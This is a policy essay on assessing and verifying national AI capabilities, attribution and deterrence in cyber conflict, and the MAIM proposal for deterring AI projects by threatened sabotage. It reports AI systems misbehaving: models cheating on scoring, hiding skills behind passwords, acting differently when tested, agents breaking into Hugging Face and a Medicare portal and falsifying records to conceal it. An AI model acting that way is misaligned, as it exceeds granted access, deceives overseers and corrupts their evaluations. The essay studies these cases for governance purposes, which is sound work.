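Access to a model does not guarantee a clear answer about what it can do. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's capabilities. A model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed when given a hundred attempts and a place to record what it has tried.

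On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions and that people can solve completely. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and passes on its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. A government worried about an enemy's model should care more about the higher score, because the enemy would use the best tools it had.

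Scoring can affect results even more than tools. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if cheating counts as failure and higher if it counts as success. Neither choice is obviously right for a rival assessing the model, because a model that cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software has not done the task but has shown some skill at exploiting software. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the two higher figures mostly show that the model's ability exceeded what the test could measure.

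Combining many tests should reduce the effect of errors in any one of them, but it may still give poor warning of the change rivals would most like to notice, a sudden acceleration in a country's AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated test results for imaginary models whose rate of improvement suddenly doubled, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. If there were a 10% chance that a real acceleration was under way, and the method never missed one, a detected acceleration would be real only about 23% of the time. This is a serious weakness if a government is prepared to sabotage projects that seem to be pulling ahead.

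Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

A developer could exploit this. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples usually brought the skill back. That is reassuring for a tester who has the model's file and can retrain it, but a foreign government that can only send the model questions cannot.

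Foreign governments may not be able to send questions to a country's strongest AI models, because companies use these models internally for weeks or months before release and may never release some of them. Public test scores therefore set only a rough minimum for what the country's laboratories can do, and outsiders do not know how far actual capability exceeds it.

### Looking for the equivalent of a nuclear test

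A convincing demonstration would show a model doing something militarily important that a weaker model could not. The best candidate so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, the institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability.

The institute used a cyber range, a computer network built for practising attacks, that imitated a company's network. A complete attack took 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave the model ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model finished the attack three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6,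 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

This is better evidence than most test scores because the model had to carry out a long chain of actions, and one mistake could end the attack. But ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May the institute reported that a newer version had finished six out of ten attempts, but the difference could be due to chance.

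The range also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The result is like an underground nuclear test, which can show that a bomb works but not that it fits on a missile. A real military target would have unusual equipment, staff who might notice an intruder, and perhaps no internet connection.

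The owner may not know how much a model would help either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes American plans to use AI to combine information from every branch of the armed forces. In 2025 the US government's auditors recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring progress on this work. The paper also cites simulations in which language models acted as national leaders. In one study, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. An army that discovered such behaviour in a crisis might decide not to use its best model.

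The most important difference from a nuclear test is that outsiders could not have detected the model's attack on the British range. The Soviet Union told nobody about its 1949 explosion, but American aircraft collected the fallout. Outsiders know about the attack only because the institute published a report, and they have to trust that the range was as difficult as the institute claimed, that nobody had trained the model on the solution, and that the published attempts were the only ones. British or American readers may find this easy, but a Chinese official might be less trusting, remembering that the United States planned to fake a hit in its interceptor tests of 1983 to mislead Moscow.

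The official could settle the matter by running the test, but China would need access to the model to do so. Access good enough for a proper test would probably also let China use the model to attack real networks, or train a similar model through distillation.

A state can prove some abilities without granting access. It could publish a proof of a famous unsolved theorem, which mathematicians anywhere could check. This would show that somebody had done something remarkable, but not that a model had done it without human help or that the model could do anything useful in a war. A state could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a software flaw, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but that nobody could produce without a description of it. After the flaw was fixed, the state could release the description so that others could confirm the match. This would prove that the state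 knew about the flaw when it published the fingerprint, but the proof would come only after the flaw had stopped being useful.

### Counting chips instead

Because tests of models are hard to trust, many researchers would rather verify the hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium and plutonium. Like those materials, the chips are difficult to make and come from few suppliers. But if the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, a country's stock of chips doesn't limit its AI capability the way its stock of plutonium limits how many bombs it can build.

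Baker makes the strongest case for the approach. He limits it to models trained on large numbers of specialized chips, and relies on a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would visit data centres, examine a sample of the chips, and check that the fingerprints matched the developer's declared runs. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so that the model stayed secret.

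Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a developer had secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

**1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%**

Inspectors can only sample chips that they know about. Baker points out that early nuclear inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments strengthened the system afterwards, and Baker argues that they could do the same with AI if they start with a limited version and extend it when the political will appears. He thinks the inspections could cost about as much as those that states already accept for nuclear materials, or less. This depends on engineers first developing methods that protect AI developers' secrets.

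Newer work concentrates on ways of cheating. In April 2026 MIRI published a study of covert distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many sites. Ten 95 MW sites would match Colossus 2, and each would be just below the size that Epoch usually tracks. The sites would lose time exchanging data. In May MIRI published a survey of how information can leak unintentionally from a data centre and which defences engineers could add to existing buildings.

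Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful that nuclear methods will work for AI. A missile inspector can measure neutrons, and any trained expert can repeat the measurement. They see no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful ability in a model before anyone uses it. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces its answers, but not well enough to convince every expert.

These positions are compatible, because Baker wants to verify how a developer trains its models, while Fujimoto and Benz want to know what the models will do. Chip inspections could confirm that nobody had exceeded an agreed limit on computation. Baker acknowledges that the limit would have to fall over time. If the computation needed to train a given model fell sixfold each year, a model that needed the full limit at the start would need only a thirty-sixth of it two years later. These inspections would also be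 more useful to a state that wants to prove its restraint than to one that wants to deter, because deterrence requires positive evidence of what a model can do.

Evaluators who work inside the companies might supply some of that evidence. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Evaluators with full access could test models before release, use the companies' best tools, and retrain a model to see whether it was hiding a skill. But they would be reporting on American companies at those companies' invitation, so their findings would be unlikely to persuade China. China would find evaluators it chose itself more convincing, but the American government would probably regard them as spies, as Saddam Hussein regarded the weapons inspectors.

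## Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Outsiders may not learn what a state's AI can do until somebody uses it against them, and then they must also work out who used it. William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally has no return address. An attacker who may escape identification therefore expects less punishment. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that doubtful attribution also links attackers' decisions, even if the attackers are otherwise unconnected.

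### Three kinds of mistake

Their model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack at a time, and sometimes none does. The defender then receives a signal, which is all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who carried it out. For a cyber attack, this might include the choice of target, the location of the servers involved and the style of the malicious code. The signal can mislead the defender in three ways.

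The defender may fail to detect an attack at all. The Stuxnet software disrupted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually found the software after it had spread to computers all over the world.

The defender may also notice an attack but blame the wrong party, an error called misidentification. In 1998 the Pentagon discovered intruders in its computer networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators in the case, known as Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

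Some attackers deliberately shift the blame to someone else. According to American officials, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea and made it look as though North Korea had done it.

Finally, the defender may perceive an attack when none took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The suspected attack was a test by hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to imitate Russian ones.

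These cases became public because somebody eventually discovered the mistake, so they show that all three errors happen but not how often they happen.

### How sure the defender has to be

The model measures everything against two costs, each set at 1. One is what an attacker suffers from retaliation, and the other is what the defender suffers from retaliating against an innocent party. Retaliation also brings the defender a benefit, *y*, which might come from disrupting the attack, discouraging later ones or satisfying a desire for revenge. The defender retaliates against a suspect when:

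***y* > probability that the suspect is innocent**

If *y* is 0.4, the defender has to be at least 60% sure who attacked before retaliating. Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who is certain of the culprit always wants to retaliate. This lets them study doubts about attribution separately from doubts about resolve, which occupied most Cold War theorists.

An attacker, for its part, attacks when:

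**gain > chance of punishment after attacking − chance of punishment after doing nothing**

A threat deters a state only if the state can avoid retaliation by not attacking, so the chance of being punished without attacking is subtracted from the chance of being punished after attacking. With perfect attribution the difference is 100 percentage points, and an attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the full harm from retaliation. Missed attacks lower the chance of punishment after attacking, and wrongful punishment raises the chance of punishment without attacking, so both reduce the difference.

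### One aggressor emboldens the others

Suppose that A and B are the only possible attackers, and that the defender notices every attack and never has a false alarm. An attack by A looks like A's work 80% of the time and like B's 20% of the time. An attack by B looks like B's work 70% of the time and like A's 30% of the time. The defender punishes B only if it is at least 60% sure that B is guilty. The table shows what happens as A becomes more likely to attack while B's probability of attacking stays at 20%.

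| | A attacks with probability 0.2 | A attacks with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B attacks and it looks like B | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Chance that A attacks and it looks like B | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Chance that B is guilty when it looks like B | 0.14 ÷ 0.18 = 78% | 0.14 ÷ 0.26 = 54% |
| Does the defender punish B? | Yes | No |

B's risk of punishment after an attack has dropped from 70% to zero because A has become the more plausible culprit, even though B has not changed its behaviour and the defender's investigators are as good as before. B now has a reason to attack more often. It could raise its probability of attacking from 0.2 to almost 0.26 before the defender was again 60% sure that B was responsible.

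B gains this cover only because A has become more aggressive relative to B. If both tripled their attacks, an attack that looked like B's would still have a 78% chance of being B's, and the defender would punish B. This is why aggression in the model doesn't lead to more aggression without limit. In some economic models of crime waves, by contrast, criminals can overstretch the police so much that a high crime rate sustains itself.

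Baliga and colleagues conclude that a state cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. They criticize the American defence and cyber strategies of 2018 for concentrating on China and Russia. If the United States paid less attention to other states, those states would attack more, which would make China and Russia less suspect. Even a much less aggressive state is unsafe to ignore, because it could attack freely if the defender blamed every attack on a more aggressive one.

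The Olympics attack fits this reasoning. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures, so Russia had someone to blame. The US National Security Agency has also reported that Russian hackers used Iranian tools in the Middle East to disguise themselves. These cases show that attackers hide behind more notorious ones. But the model predicts that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea and Iran had behaved better, which is much harder to test and which these cases don't establish.

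American restraint toward China also has more than one possible explanation. In the early 2000s, in a series of intrusions called Titan Rain, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), an account of an earlier version of the model, says that the United States did not retaliate because it could not be sure the Chinese government was responsible. The culprits might have been Chinese civilians, or another country using computers in China. That doubt was real, but Washington might have held back even with proof, because Titan Rain was espionage, which the United States also practises and which governments tend to punish less severely than destruction.

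### When better evidence weakens deterrence

One would expect any improvement in attribution to strengthen deterrence. In the model some improvements always do, and others can make matters worse.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger |
| More attacks noticed, with the new ones always traced correctly | Stronger |
| More attacks noticed, with no change in how well the defender identifies culprits | Stronger |
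| Attacks that used to cast suspicion on the wrong party go unnoticed instead | Stronger |
| More attacks noticed, but the new ones are especially hard to trace | Sometimes weaker |
| Certainty about some attacks that already led to retaliation | Sometimes weaker |

False alarms matter because they let every suspect claim that there was no attack. In the earlier example, A and B each attack with a probability of 0.2, and nobody attacks 60% of the time. If those quiet periods have a 10% chance of producing a false alarm that points to B, the chance that B is guilty when an alarm points to B falls from 78% to 58%, and the defender no longer punishes B. Halving the false alarm rate raises that chance to 67%, which is high enough for the defender to punish B again.

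According to the fourth row of the table, a defender can gain from noticing less, which sounds perverse. In the earlier case, A attacks with a probability of 0.6, and a fifth of A's attacks look like B's. The defender punishes nobody for those attacks because it isn't sure enough of either suspect. If it didn't notice them at all, A would be no safer than before, but any attack that looked like B's would certainly be B's, so the defender could punish B. This argument covers only retaliation. A real defender also wants to notice attacks to repair the damage and shut the intruder out.

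The paper illustrates the fifth row with an invented case in which Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of these Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure about apparently Israeli attacks and stops retaliating altogether. As a result of the better detection, Israel goes from attacking at 80% of its opportunities to 100%, and Saudi Arabia from 50% to 100%.

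A second invented case, with North Korea as the only attacker, shows the danger of too much certainty. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States retaliates when it is at least half sure. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers accompanies three quarters of attacks, but it also appears in a quarter of periods without one. North Korea attacks in 25% of its opportunities, because at that rate suspicious traffic is exactly as likely to mean an attack as a false alarm.

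American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in a quarter of attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked. When they see suspicious traffic without the code, they are less confident than before, since a real attack might have contained it. At the old attack rate, there would now be only a 40% chance that such traffic was an attack, which is too low for the United States to retaliate. Punishing only the quarter of attacks in which analysts find the code wouldn't deter a state whose gain from an attack is a third of its loss from punishment. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until it attacks at 33% of its opportunities and the ambiguous evidence is again strong enough for the United States to retaliate.

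These perverse results arise only if attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. If they don't know about an improvement, it can only help the defender. Better evidence also makes retaliation more accurate at any given rate of attack. The examples therefore justify care in choosing which improvements to fund and advertise, but they are a poor reason to forgo better evidence altogether.

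### False flags and promises made in advance

In an extension of the model, an attacker who can imitate others does best to imitate a state that is aggressive and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. The second trait helps an impostor who can copy the state's recognizable marks. If the state's attacks nearly always carry those marks, a defender who sees them becomes very confident that the state is guilty.

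In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, an intrusion into government and commercial networks around the world that originated in China. They thought the Chinese government might be responsible, but so might another state operating from Chinese territory to mislead investigators. China's reputation for hacking gives other attackers a reason to imitate it, which makes China's own denials more plausible.

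The attackers in the model care only about their own gains and punishments, not about making the party they imitate suffer. Sandeep Baliga went beyond the model when he told Kellogg Insight that anyone who wanted to start a war between the United States and China would have every reason to stage an attack that looked Chinese. That would be a catalytic war, and it would be cheaper to attempt than one started with a submarine or a smuggled bomb.

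A defender can improve its position by committing itself in advance, as Kennedy did when he promised to treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack. In the model, a defender that can make binding commitments always faces fewer attacks. It should promise to retaliate after some kinds of evidence on which it would otherwise be reluctant to act. But it may do better to promise less retaliation after very ambiguous evidence, because when attacks become rarer, a faint sign of one is more likely to be a false alarm. It should direct its toughest promises at adversaries whose attacks are easy to trace or who are close to deciding against an attack, and these may not be the most aggressive adversaries.

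In the model, giving the defender a more destructive way to retaliate always strengthens deterrence. Adding a milder weapon can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure of the culprit may be tempted to use that weapon instead of a harsher one. Baliga and colleagues see some support here for the American nuclear policy of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a devastating cyber attack. They acknowledge that the model omits objections such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out any response to the defender's retaliation, which is a serious omission when the suspect has nuclear weapons.

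A defender may also try to make attackers believe that its retaliation would hurt. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender who can signal its retaliatory capability but cannot reliably identify attackers. The signals sometimes deter attacks. In another outcome, which the paper calls somewhat counter-intuitive, the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

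### What an AI company can see

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warn that AI might make confident attribution impossible. They write that AI might lead to attacks that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyber attacks or attacks with biological weapons that take effect after a long delay. Attackers might also use AI to spread disinformation about who was responsible. The paper describes no case in which AI has already prevented attribution.

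AI could also make attackers harder to identify. Investigators often recognize a hacking group by its habits, including how its members write code, but code from an AI model may look much the same whoever asked for it. AI also helps less skilled groups carry out attacks, which lengthens the list of suspects. But it can help investigators when attackers use a company's model over the internet, because every request goes to the company's computers, where staff may notice a pattern.

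In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude models in a spying campaign that targeted about thirty organizations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organizations and the authorities. Because Anthropic could see what the users asked for and how Claude responded, it could see more of the campaign than any single victim could.

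Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and China denied involvement. A company's records mainly show what an account did, and a spy can open an account under a false name. Linking the accounts to a government takes further evidence, which Anthropic did not publish. Security researchers complained that the report also lacked the technical details other defenders normally use to check such findings. Some doubted its claim that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work.

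How much Claude did is a separate question from who was instructing it. None of the criticisms shows that Anthropic named the wrong country, though they do show that the public had to take Anthropic's word for it. The American government could ask Anthropic for its evidence before deciding how to respond. Other governments might find the accusation harder to assess, and the Chinese government can point out that Anthropic has campaigned for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

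An attacker can avoid this kind of scrutiny by downloading an openly released model and running it on its own computers, where the developer receives no record of the requests. A state with its own advanced model can also avoid it. If the attacker rents computers, the rental company may know who paid for them but will usually know much less about what they were used for. The campaigns that AI companies expose therefore probably include a disproportionate share of careless attackers.

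Like the North Korean code in the invented example, company records are excellent evidence that appears in only some attacks. If governments come to expect an AI company to expose Chinese spies, they may find an accusation without such records less convincing, and retaliate less often when the evidence is weaker. Missing records would be no reason for doubt if every serious attacker avoided company-run models and governments knew it, but GTG-1002 shows that at least one capable group used one.

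### Attacks that nobody ordered

The attackers in the model all choose to attack because they expect to gain. AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions with little supervision, can attack without anyone choosing to.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying records. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

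An Australian case took longer to be reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government did not receive a report until September.

| Incident | When it happened | When responsibility became known |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Detected in mid-September 2025 | Public accusation in November 2025, which China denied |
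| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Australian Medicare | June 2026 | Reported to the government in September |

In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover that its agents were behind it. For the last four of those days, the public knew about the attack but not about the agents' role. The two businesses involved were on friendly terms and could wait for an answer. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials might have spent those nine days preparing a response to what looked like an American attack, and the falsified records would have made it harder for them to find out what had happened. An attack can therefore leave misleading evidence even when no person planned a false flag.

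Accidents also weaken deterrence of deliberate attacks. In the first column of the table about A and B, the defender was 78% sure that an attack that looked like B's came from B. Suppose agents that nobody told to attack carry out a third of the attacks from B's territory. The chance that B's government ordered the attack is then 78% × 2/3, or 52%. A defender who must be 60% sure that an attack was deliberate before retaliating will not retaliate. Even perfect tracing would raise the figure only to 67%, because the defender still wouldn't know whether B's government ordered the attack.

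A guilty government could use this doubt as an excuse. Press argued that no sane leader would risk his country on the chance that an enemy would believe rogue officials had given away a nuclear bomb. The argument is weaker for a cyber attack that does limited damage, because the leader has much less to lose if the excuse fails.

A defender could hold a government responsible for any attack by an agent running in its country, regardless of intent. The government would then have a strong reason to make companies control their agents. But the defender would sometimes punish states for accidents they had tried to prevent. Companies might also hide incidents they would otherwise report, just as governments might hide the theft of a nuclear weapon if they expected to be blamed for it. OpenAI's admission settled who was behind the July attack, and a harsh rule could discourage companies from making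 similar admissions.

Threatening the agent itself may be pointless. Generous and colleagues argue that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence depends on, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force might not influence it. They describe a system that can copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity, which goes well beyond anything reported about the July agents. Even for those agents, though, deterrence could have worked only through the people who ran them, because no government had threatened the agents with anything they had been trained to avoid.

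### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to create a way of warning each other about AI incidents. The White House announced this on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, along with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one has "AI". Officials had already held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

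Two months later, there is little sign that the channel is working. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

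The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not publicly settle these questions. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing had objected. The next round of the AI dialogue is due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

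The governments also have to decide which incidents deserve an alert. The news site Arab48 reported that, before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyber attacks by non-state groups. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

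Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. In the 2026 Hugging Face attack, for example, Washington could not have warned anyone until OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, a week after the attack had ended.

An alert also has to be believable. If a government says "it was an accident" after being accused, that is what Fearon called cheap talk, because a guilty government would say the same. An alert sent before the victim has noticed anything is more convincing, because a deliberate attacker who sent one would expose its own operation. Sharing the agent's records and shutting the agent down would also help, although Triolo warned that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

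A working alert channel would make silence more suspicious. Suppose half of all serious intrusions are accidents, and the responsible government sends an early alert for 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks. After an alert, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50% to 92%. Without one, it falls to 30%, so the victim becomes 70% sure that the intrusion was deliberate. This would help to deter real attackers, who would find it harder to pass off an attack as an accident. But it would also endanger an innocent government whose companies were slow to report. If a company's AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign ministry in June and the company said nothing until September, the ministry could spend three months treating the accident as an attack.

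## Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

A government that doubts whether it could trace an AI attack, or survive one, might try to stop its rival from building the AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), argues that great powers will come to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Mutual Assured Destruction of the Cold War.

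MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. The forecast, which Delaney summarizes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence. The advice is to make such interventions less dangerous by discussing thresholds, opening projects to inspection and starting with mild forms of sabotage.

### From fear to restraint

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state that alone controlled such a system could develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might find a way to disarm even a nuclear rival. A state that built the system and lost control of it would also endanger everyone else. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to stay under control, and a promise of peaceful use does little to reassure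 them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that Russia would take no comfort in such a promise from the United States.

Rivals must also detect the danger in advance. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for capable spies to get in. They most want governments to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, each generation designing the next.

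The rivals also need a way to interfere. They could covertly spoil a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on the computers, or bomb the data centre. They could also cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If every government knows that its rivals can and would do these things, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance, so none should begin one.

Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that this last step depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. If the United States is ahead, China has to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States has to prefer giving up some AI development to war with China. But each side may expect the other to give way. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses.

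Critics also doubt that one country could pull so far ahead. Lonergan cites MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could quickly turn a few months' lead into an enormous one. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, expects many small and uneven steps instead. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that even brilliant discoveries would take years to test and turn into products. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that dominance requires somebody to stay in control of the AI, which a very fast recursion would make less likely.

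MAIM could still operate even if these critics were right, as long as governments disagreed with them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect submarines and mobile missiles even from a superintelligence. But they warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

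### A threat to prevent, not to punish

Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck an AI project before it produces anything to attack with, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM's threat is closer to denial than to deterrence by punishment, because the offender mainly loses the project itself.

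Nuclear strategists usually advise, as Wohlstetter did, building weapons that can survive a first strike, but MAIM requires AI projects to be vulnerable to one. Its supporters advise states not to protect their data centres so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. The original proposal also favours building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. Mazarr objects that Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on both being permanently ready to strike first.

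*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

**V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 1,020. With a 10% chance, the prize must exceed 9,100. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, *π* is close to zero for each, so neither has a reason to strike and both can safely wait.

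The paper models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In this model, the loser has no second strike. The winner dominates the loser if the AI obeys it, and both face ruin if the AI doesn't, so a state that is behind cannot count on surviving if it waits. This conclusion depends on the assumption that winning the race brings total domination, which Mazarr and others dispute.

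Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike retaliation, does not require attribution. If ambitious AI projects keep failing, governments may stop launching them even when nobody knows who is responsible. But they also want states to use mild sabotage to communicate growing alarm, which doesn't work if the victim fails to recognize the sabotage. Iran, for example, failed to recognize Stuxnet for more than a year. A victim that does recognize sabotage may still blame the wrong country.

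### Seeing a project in time

A state can still deter the use of a rival's new missiles if it discovers them a year late, but a year after a rival builds a superintelligence, it may be too late to sabotage the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to expect states to miss such projects until it is too late. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.

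Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as measures of progress, when better algorithms, model designs and uses of data could matter just as much. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced work still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. This helps a rival find the places where a recursion could happen, but it doesn't help the rival tell whether one has begun.

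Progress might also be too fast for the observers. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis questions whether rivals could detect dangerous progress and stop it before it produced smarter-than-human systems. He fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. If a government needed six weeks to detect a recursion, two to decide what to do and four to carry out the sabotage, it could stop a recursion that took a year but not one that took a month. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion proved too late a threshold, inspections could support an earlier one.

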